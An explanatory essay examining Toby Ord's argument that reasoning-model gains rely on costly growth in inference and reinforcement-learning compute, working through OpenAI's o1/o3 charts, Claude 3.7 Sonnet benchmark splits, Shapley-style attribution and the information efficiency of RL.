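# Do gains in reasoning models depend on unsustainable growth in compute?

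## What kinds of compute does a reasoning model use, and what would make their growth unsustainable?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in September 2024, and the other leading AI companies soon released their own. These models did much better than their predecessors at mathematics, programming and science questions. They also used much more compute, meaning the amount of computation a system carries out.

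During 2025 Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argued in a series of essays that much of the improvement in reasoning models came from using more compute on every answer. He also argued that the new training method had been cheap only because companies began by using so little of it, and that costs would soon slow the trend. If he is right, the slowdown might leave an opening for a way of learning that needs less compute, perhaps one closer to how the brain learns. Whether he is right depends largely on which kind of compute one means and how one defines "unsustainable".

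### Where the compute goes

A reasoning model first goes through pretraining, in which it predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Researchers track progress by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls steadily but very slowly as compute grows. Ord estimates that it scales as compute to the power of about -0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, or twenty doublings. Companies paid for such increases anyway. By his estimate, each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as its predecessor.

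Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts a maths problem or a piece of code, an automatic check marks the result, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of steps that led to correct results more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reports that the model learned in this way to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. RL needs results that can be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task where RL is hard to apply, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

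After training, every use of the model takes inference compute. The model produces its output token by token, so a chain of reasoning thirty times as long takes roughly thirty times as much compute. The practice attempts during RL are runs of the model too, but they count as training compute because the developer runs them before release. Running the model repeatedly on one question also takes more compute. OpenAI used both longer reasoning and repeated attempts with o1. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, its older model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. With one long attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

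On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord compared the model to an employee. More pretraining compute is like more years of school and university, while more inference compute is like giving the same employee 100 or 1,000 minutes to write a report instead of ten.

The training cost per answer falls as a model is used more, but the inference cost per answer does not. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training and the model answers a billion questions. Training then adds ten cents to the cost of each answer, or one cent if usage grows to ten billion questions. Now suppose each answer costs one cent of inference, and the company gets better results by letting the model write thirty times as much. Each answer then costs thirty cents of inference, however many questions the model answers. By Ord's figures, RL added something like 1% to the training cost of the earliest reasoning models, while their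 best results took about thirty times the inference. The big AI companies were already spending more on running their models than on training them, so the increase in inference mattered far more to their finances.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, disputes how long the burden lasts but agrees that serving more users does not dilute it. As Ord notes, though, scaling up pretraining also tends to raise the cost of each use, because it usually means a bigger model, which costs more to run.

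### How to read a logarithmic cost axis

Nearly all the evidence comes from charts that plot capability against compute or cost. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute or cost by ten. OpenAI's launch of o1 included two of these charts, one for RL compute and one for inference compute, and in both the points rise in a fairly straight line. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reproduces a later version with the relative amounts marked, and both compute axes span a factor of 100.

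On the inference chart, o1's score on the AIME climbs from roughly 20% to 80% across that span. Ord finds the same climb for the same hundredfold increase with quite a variety of models and benchmarks. Here is what the straight line amounts to, counting the compute at the starting point as one unit:

| Compute per question | Score | Extra compute for the latest 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – |
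| 10 | 50% | 9 |
| 100 | 80% | 90 |

The second 30 points take ten times as much compute as the first 30, and each doubling of compute adds about nine points. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the score can't keep rising in a straight line, because another tenfold increase would take it to 110%. Over a wide enough range, the curve is S-shaped, flat at the bottom and top and straight in the middle.

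In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), Ord warned that many people were misreading charts that plot results against cost on a logarithmic scale. A straight line means exponential growth when the logarithm is on the vertical axis, but on these charts it means that costs grow exponentially while results improve in equal steps. Ord calls this the signature of brute force, though he guesses that o1 does better than that. Bradley Brown and colleagues ran ordinary language models up to thousands of times on the same problem and kept the best solution, and their results also formed nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80%. So a straight line alone doesn't show whether a company has found a clever method or is running more attempts.

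Ord's main example was o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, a preview of o3 scored up to 88%, compared with 32% for the best o1 result. The most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest o1, OpenAI had tuned it for this benchmark, and nobody had published results for the two models at the same cost, so the gain was not clear evidence of three months of progress, as many people took it to be. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person would do the same task for $3. Ord assumed that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year, a factor of three from better algorithms and 1.4 from cheaper chips. At that pace a thousandfold gap takes five years to close, so he concluded that OpenAI had given an early look at what would be available at an ordinary price in 2030.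 He acknowledged that the fourfold figure was shaky, and the five-year estimate depends entirely on it.

On such a chart, a steeper curve would impress him more than one shifted to the left. A shift to the left reduces the compute needed for every score by a constant factor, which is useful but modest when compute needs grow exponentially. He compares a steeper curve to alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. Pruning halves the exponent, so a search of 10,000 positions shrinks to about 100. A higher ceiling would also count as real progress, for example if the old method levelled off at 40% and the new one at 80%.

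### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so people who follow AI over several years use two other measures. One is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR publishes for each model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent has an even chance of completing. It measures difficulty, and the AI may finish much faster than the person. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

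Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, with more weight on the most informative benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

That conversion makes the 20 points between those two models equal to about a sixteenfold increase in task length. Steady gains on the index are therefore exponential gains in time horizon. The same models can show poor returns to compute when plotted by index score, but exponential growth in compute yielding exponential growth in task length when plotted by time horizon.

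Both measures are imperfect. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's older tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. Its November 2026 update adds much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities it tracks are also getting harder to measure.

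### Three meanings of "unsustainable"

People who call the growth in compute unsustainable may mean that the inputs cannot keep growing. Chips, electricity and investors' money are finite, so anything that needs ten times more of them for each equal gain will eventually hit a limit. How soon that happens depends on how fast supply grows and how much revenue the models bring in.

"Unsustainable" may also mean that the AI costs more than the person it replaces. The relevant number is the cost ratio, which is the AI's cost for a task divided by a person's. For the o3 puzzles it was about 1,000. Ord suggested in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the wages for that job, in which case their arrival would change little at first. He told 80,000 Hours that a system that might have cost a dollar an hour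 could instead cost $10,000 an hour.

Rising spending per task does not by itself show that progress depends on unsustainable growth in compute, because models may be doing larger tasks. Ryan Greenblatt makes this distinction in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* by comparing what a model costs with what a person would cost for the same task. If a new model does a task that would take a person twice as long as the old model's task, and spends twice as much on it, the ratio of model cost to human cost is unchanged. If it spends ten times as much on that longer task, the ratio rises fivefold. Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from a rising ratio, and he suspects that this was not the main source of progress in 2025.

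Finally, "unsustainable" can mean that the gain was a one-time benefit of starting from a low base. If a company uses 1% as much compute on RL as on pretraining, it can increase RL tenfold and its total training cost barely changes, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Progress can slow at that point even without a chip shortage, because further increases in RL are no longer cheap.

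These problems can occur separately. An AI may cost far less than an engineer even when its maker cannot buy enough chips to serve everyone who wants it, and the easy gains from scaling up RL can run out in a year when both chips and customers are plentiful.

### The argument of 2025

Ord made his case over several essays. Put in order, and with the further step about a rival method added at the end, it goes like this:

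1. Pretraining has stalled. The press reported in late 2024 that GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the compute of GPT-4, had disappointed OpenAI, and other leading companies reportedly had similar trouble. A shortage of high-quality text may be the reason. The claim is about practical usefulness: Ord is neutral on whether the mathematical relation between compute and loss still holds.
2. Most of the gain in reasoning models needs longer answers. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, attributes between 63% and 92% of the improvement on three benchmarks to the extra text, and the rest to RL making the model better at a given length.
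3. RL scales poorly. By the estimate of Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, developers need 10,000 times the RL compute to match what 100 times the inference compute delivers, and by late 2025 the low base was nearly used up.
4. So costs will bind. With pretraining stalled and RL about to become expensive, inference is the main thing left to scale, and somebody has to pay for it at every use.
5. So progress slows, and another method may catch up. Ord expects the push that extra compute has given AI since 2020 to be about half as strong from here on. He adds that growing inputs may have been hiding basic weaknesses in the learning algorithms. It is a short step from there to a brain-like method, one that nobody has yet found, which would need far less compute and could overtake the current approach.

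The fourth step depends on the first three. If pretraining starts to produce gains again, for example, developers can put their compute there, however badly RL scales. The fourth step also assumes that the price of a long answer does not fall faster than answers get longer. The last step needs more support than the earlier steps provide, because a slowdown in one method does not produce a better one.

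In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online exchange from February, Ord allowed that new kinds of scaling may keep arriving, one S-curve on top of another, as happened with Moore's law, the long run of steady improvement in computer chips. He expected a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing only from 2027. He also said he would not be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising in the meantime, partly because companies were spending more on inference, and a benchmark that ignores cost might barely show the problem he was describing.

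## How much of the first reasoning models' gain came from longer answers?

The second step of Ord's argument is that most of the gain in reasoning models depends on longer answers. He based this on one pair of Claude models, in an analysis published on 3 October 2025 that argued against the common view that RL is a fairly cheap way to train a smarter model. Supporters of that view often pointed out that reasoning models beat their predecessors at maths and science even with the thinking switched off. Ord's argument about costs depends on how much of the gain remains when answers stay short.

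### Ord's calculation

Separating the two effects requires comparing a reasoning model with its base model, the model its developer started from. Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI had already run both on the same benchmarks and counted the tokens they produced. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with different limits on how much it writes before answering, so it has several points on a chart, while the base model has one.

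On MATH level 5, the hardest problems in a collection from high-school maths competitions, the calculation went like this:

1. Plot each score against the number of output tokens, with the tokens on a logarithmic axis. The points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall close to a straight line.
2. Follow the line back to the number of tokens the base model used. This gives the score to expect from Claude 3.7 Sonnet if its answers were as short as the base model's.
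3. Subtract the base model's actual score. The difference is 6 points, which Ord calls the RL boost.
4. Follow the line forward to answers about 30 times as long as the base model's. This adds another 28 points, which Ord credits to inference scaling.

The total gain is 34 points, so 82% of it came with longer answers. Ord did the same for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and for OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME exam.

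| Benchmark | RL boost (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The same line also shows how much longer answers would have to be to match the RL boost. A thirtyfold increase in length is about one and a half tenfold increases, so the MATH score rises roughly 19 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the length of the answer adds about 6 points.

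Ord's calculation depends on choosing the right base model. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its extended thinking as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which makes Ord's pairing plausible but leaves open what else went into the upgrade. Ord argues that a mistake here would only strengthen his conclusion, because any other improvements made before the RL would account for some of the 6 points and leave even less for RL. That is right about the 6 points, but a better starting model might also gain more from a longer answer. Ord's method would credit that extra gain to length, so the error could run in either direction.

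The straight line is also a simplification. If some of the reasoning model's scores are close to 100%, where the real curve flattens, a straight line through them is too shallow. Extending it back to short answers gives scores that are too high, which overstates the RL boost. Near 0% the error goes the other way, because the real curve levels off while the straight line keeps falling. Ord acknowledges that the straight line is partly responsible for the extreme 92% on Mock AIME. He also tried S-shaped curves and still found that RL contributed much less than length.

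### Why Epoch AI got about half

Earlier in 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg had used the same pair of models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* and found a roughly even split. They expressed the gain as a multiple of pretraining compute instead of in percentage points. For a family of models, they fitted an S-curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute. Then they read off how much compute the curve would require for the reasoning model's score and divided it by the amount the base model had used. For the Claude pair the ratio was about ten, with estimates from 1 to 100, which means reasoning raised the score about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute would have.

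Ho and Berg divided up that factor of ten by looking at Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off. They attributed its advantage over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to training, and the further gain from extended thinking to longer answers. Each accounted for about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about three if the total is ten.

Even with thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Epoch AI's runs, and extended thinking multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg mentioned the extra length without thinking as a reason for doubt but still counted its effect as a gain from training, while Ord counted it as a gain from longer answers.

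That choice seems to explain most of the disagreement. On Ord's line for MATH, making answers two or three times as long adds about 6 to 9 points. With the 6-point boost from RL, the model with thinking switched off should score 12 to 15 points above the base model, which is 34% to 44% of the whole gain. RL's share is therefore 18% if the extra length of ordinary answers counts as inference, and around 40% if it counts as training. Ord's accounting is better for working out who pays, because a token costs the same whether or not the model produces it in a thinking mode.

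### The credit depends on the order

Both estimates treat RL and answer length as separate sources of the gain, but they aren't quite separate, because RL helped make the extra length useful. To use Ord's comparison from the 80,000 Hours podcast, an employee who always hands in a report after ten minutes gains nothing from a deadline of 1,000 minutes.

Ord's method adds RL first, at the old answer length, so it attributes 6 points of the MATH gain to RL and the other 28 to longer answers. Lengthening the answers first could give a different split. If we assume for illustration that the base model would gain nothing from longer answers, RL would then account for all 34 points. Neither order is the correct one, since Anthropic changed both things at once.

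| Order of the changes | Points credited to RL | Points credited to length |
|---|---|---|
| RL first, then longer answers | 6 | 28 |
| Longer answers first, then RL | 34 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 20 | 14 |

The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint product, averages over the possible orders of adding RL and length. On MATH, it lowers length's share of the gain from 82% to 41%. It also credits RL with 16.5 of the 24 points on GPQA Diamond and 26.5 of the 49 on Mock AIME, so RL's share goes from a minority to a majority on all three benchmarks, although the data are the same. These shares, too, reflect a choice about how to divide the gain, not a finding about the model. On MATH, only 6 of the 34 points come from RL alone. The other 28 need both RL and length, and averaging credits half of them to each.

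### Can a base model use the extra compute?

How much this matters depends on how realistic the assumption is, and for length it seems close. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* notes that models with modest training after the pretraining stage, such as the original GPT-4, gain little when users ask them to think longer. Some don't produce longer answers even when asked. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a small model from Qwen, a family of open models by the Chinese company Alibaba, that nearly always stopped before filling a budget of 16,000 tokens, so a larger budget made no difference.

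Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They used RL to train a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, so their comparison avoids Ord's uncertainty about the base model. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised the average score from 10.0% to 19.3%, while the average answer length grew from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens.

They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. These substitutions recovered 90.5% of the gain and lengthened the answers to 6,217 tokens, nearly the RL model's length.

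The RL model writes "Wait" about six times per answer, often just before checking a step, and other researchers have used the word to make models reason for longer. But when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write it at fixed places, its score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. So besides a push to continue, the base model needed to know when checking was worthwhile, which it learned from RL.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that their recovery percentages overlap, so they cannot be added together. Forcing every answer to begin with "Alright", as the RL model's answers do, recovers 35% of the gain on its own, but the 90.5% already includes the effect of that opening word. The same caution applies to any division of the gain between RL and length.

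But extra compute can also help a base model through repeated attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level arithmetic problems that a small Qwen maths model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29 at least once. On the harder AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues found that with 256 attempts, the base model got a correct answer to 61.6% of the problems and the RL model to 61.4%.

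Such figures flatter the base model, because they count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. Somebody still has to pick the right attempt out of 256. That is feasible for code that comes with tests, and much less so for most questions people ask. A fairer comparison takes the most common answer. Averaging the four exam years that Zhang and colleagues report gives these scores:

| Model | One attempt | Most common of 16 answers |
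|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| After RL | 19.3% | 25.8% |

The order of the changes hardly matters here. RL adds about 9 points with or without voting, and voting adds about 6.5 points with or without RL. The figures are noisy, since one problem is worth 0.8 points, and the RL model's single attempts are twice as long as the base model's. Still, the figures suggest that the ambiguity in Ord's split comes from answer length specifically, not from inference compute in general. Voting is also an inefficient substitute for RL. Sixteen attempts by the base model take about 52,000 tokens, eight times as many as one attempt by the RL model, and score lower.

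### What the 82% can and cannot mean

Ord's percentage is useful to a buyer deciding how many tokens to pay for. Getting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best MATH score meant paying for about thirty times as many tokens, and a buyer who paid only for answers of the old length could expect about 6 of the 34 points. That is enough to support the step in Ord's argument that the headline gains came with a much higher cost per answer. Epoch AI accepted in its February 2026 reply that the gains from RL come largely with longer outputs.

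The 82% figure is a poor guide to what caused the gain, and it does not show that Anthropic could have had most of the improvement without RL by letting Claude 3.5 Sonnet run longer. Epoch AI says RL has made some tasks possible, including many of METR's, that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of inference compute. Harder tasks often need more steps anyway, whether those steps are reasoning, computer commands or finished text.

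The 82% also does not predict how much of the gain from the next increase in RL will come from longer answers. Ord measured one jump, from no reasoning training to some. He estimates separately that a further tenfold increase in RL would improve performance only a little at a fixed answer length. The three benchmarks also favour reasoning models. When Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts across Epoch AI's collection, roughly 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, so those have no gain to attribute to longer answers.

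### Newer models

Ord said it would be more important to compare successive generations of reasoning models. More RL might lift the whole line, steepen it, or let the model use even longer answers. He explained that outsiders struggle to find out because a new public model also contains every other improvement its developer has made, which inflates the apparent boost from RL.

The 2026 comparisons have this limitation, but they do show how the curves changed. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped models by half-year of release and averaged the ten best at each level of token use. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and they could generally use more tokens before their scores levelled off. The points gained per additional token showed no consistent trend across benchmarks. Later gains therefore did not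 come only from longer answers.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with the same budgets of up to 30 million tokens per attempt. The newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A comparison at a small budget can miss much of that advantage. This matters for Ord's RL boost, which he measured at the base model's short answer length, where skill at using long answers helps least.

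Capping two models' answers at the same length is a flawed way to compare them, because cutting off an answer differs from training a model to write a shorter one. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off, under the same output limits, on the full test set of 1,319 school-level maths problems. At a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% without thinking, while 98.6% of its answers with thinking hit the limit. At 512 tokens, the thinking answers that finished were right 99% of the time, but most still hadn't finished, and thinking caught up only at 2,048. Taken at face value, the results at the tightest limits would suggest that thinking lowers accuracy. Ord avoided this problem by estimating scores from the line for complete answers.

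Open models come closer to a proper repetition, because their developers publish intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on one such family, gives scores for a reasoning model with 7 billion weights after each stage of its later training. The model first learned to imitate long reasoning texts written by other reasoning models, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and then went through RL. On the 2025 AIME it scored 57.6% after imitation, 62.7% after the paired answers and 64.6% after RL. On the 2024 exam, RL lowered its score from 74.6% to 71.6%. So most of the ability to use long answers was there before the model's own RL began. But the model gained that ability by imitating models that had already been through RL, which makes it even harder to separate the effect of RL from the effect of length.

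*When2Think* (2026) compared accuracy with token use in the same family, at 7 and 32 billion weights. RL lengthened the reasoning but improved accuracy only modestly. The paper's explanation is that this kind of RL rewards correct results and doesn't penalize length, so it favors writing more whenever that raises the chance of success even slightly. On that account, some of the extra length in early reasoning models was there because training never discouraged it. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially shorter between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, which fits this explanation. The thirtyfold increase that Ord measured was therefore partly the result of one developer's choice in early 2025, and developers can train models to need fewer tokens.

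## How poorly does reinforcement learning scale?

If more RL made a model much better at a given answer length, developers could spend the compute for that improvement once, in training, instead of at every use. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published on 20 October 2025, Ord concluded that this would take far too much compute. He estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more RL compute, a figure that comes fairly directly from OpenAI's own charts. He also estimated that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. That estimate also relies on a rough conversion from other research, and a modest error in any input changes it enormously.

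### The slope of the o1 charts

Ord compared the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 charts, each of which covers a hundredfold range of compute:

1. With 100 times more inference compute, the AIME score rises from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase.
2. With 100 times more RL compute, the score rises from about 33% to 66%. That is 33 points, or about 16.5 for each tenfold increase.
3. The RL line is therefore about half as steep, and the same rise takes twice as many orders of magnitude. Going from 20% to 80% took two orders of magnitude of inference, so it should take four of RL, which is a factor of 10,000.

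The last step extends the RL line past both ends of the chart. A chart from OpenAI's launch video for o3 covers more of the range. It uses another version of the AIME and follows o1's training over three orders of magnitude and o3's over one more, and the score rises from about 26% to 88%. The exact factor depends on whether one fits a straight line to these figures or an S-curve that levels off at 0% and 100%:

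| Chart | RL compute for 20% to 80%, straight line | RL compute for 20% to 80%, S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| o1 only (33% to 66% over 100 times) | 4,300 times | 11,000 times |
| o1 and o3 (26% to 88% over 10,000 times) | 7,400 times | 4,500 times |

So 10,000 is a fair round number, if a little high. But the charts aren't independent evidence, because both come from OpenAI, both use an AIME exam, and three of the four orders of magnitude on the o3 chart belong to o1's training. The final tenfold step goes from one model to another, so it may include improvements unrelated to RL compute.

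Ord also looked for the pattern in finished models. If RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain, then ten times as much RL compute should help about as much as three times as many tokens, since three is roughly the square root of ten. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and, as predicted, o1 needs about three times as many tokens to reach o3's score. Similarly, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems.

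The GPT-5 comparison is a weak check because Ord had no figure for how much RL went into that model. He assumed ten times o3's amount, which is what his rule predicts. If the true figure were only three times, tripling the RL would have had the same effect as tripling the tokens, and RL would scale as well as inference. But any other improvements OpenAI made between the models also contribute to the threefold gap, which makes RL look better than it is.

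### From 10,000 to 1,000,000

Ord then asked how much more RL compute would equal a "GPT-level" jump, the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute from one GPT generation to the next. According to Ord, Jones (2021) and Epoch AI both estimate that matching 100 times more training takes roughly 1,000 times more inference, or three orders of magnitude. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so it would take roughly 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

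Ord illustrates the scale with Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. A million times more compute would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres the size of the original and using five years of the whole world's electricity.

The steps in this estimate have very different levels of support:

| Quantity | Ord's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
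| Inference compute to go from 20% to 80% | 100 times | Measured on several models and benchmarks |
| RL compute to go from 33% to 66% | 100 times | Read off OpenAI's chart, for the AIME only |
| RL compute to go from 20% to 80% | 10,000 times | Extended from the o1 chart, with support from the o3 chart |
| Inference compute to match 100 times the pretraining | 1,000 times | Rough estimates by other researchers |
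| RL compute to match 100 times the pretraining | 1,000,000 times | Calculated from the rows above |

The estimate is very sensitive to how much worse RL scales than pretraining, because that ratio multiplies the exponent. In the online discussion of the essay, a reader whom Ord addresses as Jacob agreed that RL scales worse, but guessed that it needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, rather than three times as many. A GPT-level jump would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, instead of a million times more. Pretraining compute grew by about 10,000 times between GPT-2 and GPT-4, though from a far smaller base, so a company might be able to plan for the low end of that range, but not for a millionfold increase.

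Another reader objected that RL and inference aren't interchangeable, arguing that GPT-5 with a great deal of inference compute beats GPT-4 with just as much, so better training raises the level at which longer answers stop helping. Ord agreed, but said that users still have to pay for the longer answers, so RL doesn't avoid rising inference costs. He also conceded that his closing remark, that AI companies may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, came across more strongly than he had intended.

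RL can still be worth the money even though it scales poorly. On a logarithmic curve, 1% more spending adds the same number of points at any level of spending. If the inference curve is twice as steep as the RL curve, 1% more spending on inference adds twice as many points as 1% more on RL. An extra dollar then adds the same number of points in either place when the total inference bill is twice the RL bill, so RL should get about a third of the combined spending, whatever the budget. Ord suggested in the discussion that RL might instead grow 100 times while inference grows 10,000 times, which would shrink RL to a tiny share, but that doesn't follow from his own curves. The model is crude because it treats RL and answer length as separate, when much of the first reasoning models' gain needed both.

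### The information argument

Eleven days before the essay on scaling, Ord offered an explanation for why RL might be so inefficient. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford's AI governance group, AIGI, he counted the bits of information that each method gives a model to learn from. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

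In pretraining, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, which is the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. A model that knows how common each token is can learn at most about 11 bits per token, and one that already predicts text well learns about 3. As a check, Ord assumed GPT-4 had about a trillion weights, which can store roughly 30 trillion bits, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That also comes to about 3 bits per token.

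RL on checkable tasks gives the model one verdict, right or wrong, at the end of a long attempt. The verdict carries at most one bit of information, which it reaches only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate it carries about 0.47 bits, and at 99% about 0.08. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 after an update in May 2025. Ord therefore estimated that RL on such problems provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For the longer tasks that METR uses, he guessed that a model writes about a million tokens per attempt. RL would then provide between tens of thousands and millions of times less information per token than pretraining.

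Ord cautioned that these figures are ceilings, and that a model may learn much less than they allow from either method. Graded marks could carry more than one bit, and many of the bits in pretraining are nearly useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He guessed that RL would keep producing strong results in the areas that companies train on, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that users kept discovering in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

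Some later evidence supports that guess. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion weights and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths. On many tasks outside maths and coding, one model improved while the other got worse. These are small models, and developers of larger ones train on many domains at once, but the result fits the idea that RL reliably improves only what it targets.

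The information argument doesn't fully explain Ord's charts, as Jacob pointed out. If RL provides 10,000 times less information per unit of compute, it needs 10,000 times more compute to reach any given score. On a logarithmic axis, that shifts the whole curve four orders of magnitude to the right but leaves it just as steep. Ord's RL curve is flatter, so the information per unit of compute would have to keep falling as training goes on. Ord accepted that his explanation didn't quite fit.

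They found that the growing length of the attempts was a possible cause. In DeepSeek's training run, the average attempt grew roughly linearly from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over about 8,000 rounds of training. If length grows in proportion to the number of rounds, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more rounds. If the score also rises with the logarithm of the number of rounds, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be at a fixed length.

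Ord said this rested on "a couple of biggish assumptions", but he thought it could explain a larger part of the pattern. It accounts for RL needing twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining, whereas the figure of 1,000,000 is based on three times as many. It also suggests a remedy, which is to limit how long the attempts get. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL that rewards correct answers but penalizes thinking time. On the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and scored higher still.

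Another reply is that some bits are more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that pretraining optimizes the wrong objective, since few people care whether a model can predict the next token of a random web page. The model learns to do useful tasks only incidentally. RL provides far fewer bits, but they all concern success at the task. A reader of Ord's essay made the related point that if ability depended on the number of bits, then o3, which got perhaps a millionth of the information in its weights from RL, would hardly differ from GPT-4o.

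RL can do a lot with few bits if the model already knows several ways to solve a problem and only has to learn which to prefer. Cheng and colleagues compared their Qwen model's approaches before and after maths RL, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the base model used three approaches, but after RL all 16 answers used binary search. Choosing one of three known approaches takes less than two bits. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that RL changed their model's preferred token at only about 4% of positions.

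About 13% of the answers after RL don't fit that account, because they used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. With only 16 samples, though, an approach may be missing just because the base model rarely uses it.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves that a little RL can suffice in a simplified setting. A small share p of the training texts shows the full working of a problem, and when p is below one third, the model has difficulty learning the task from pretraining alone. RL then brings it to perfect accuracy, and the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, so cutting p from 10% to 0.1% only about triples it. In each round the model trains on its own correct attempts, which makes answers with full working more common in the next round, and its answers get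 longer as it improves.

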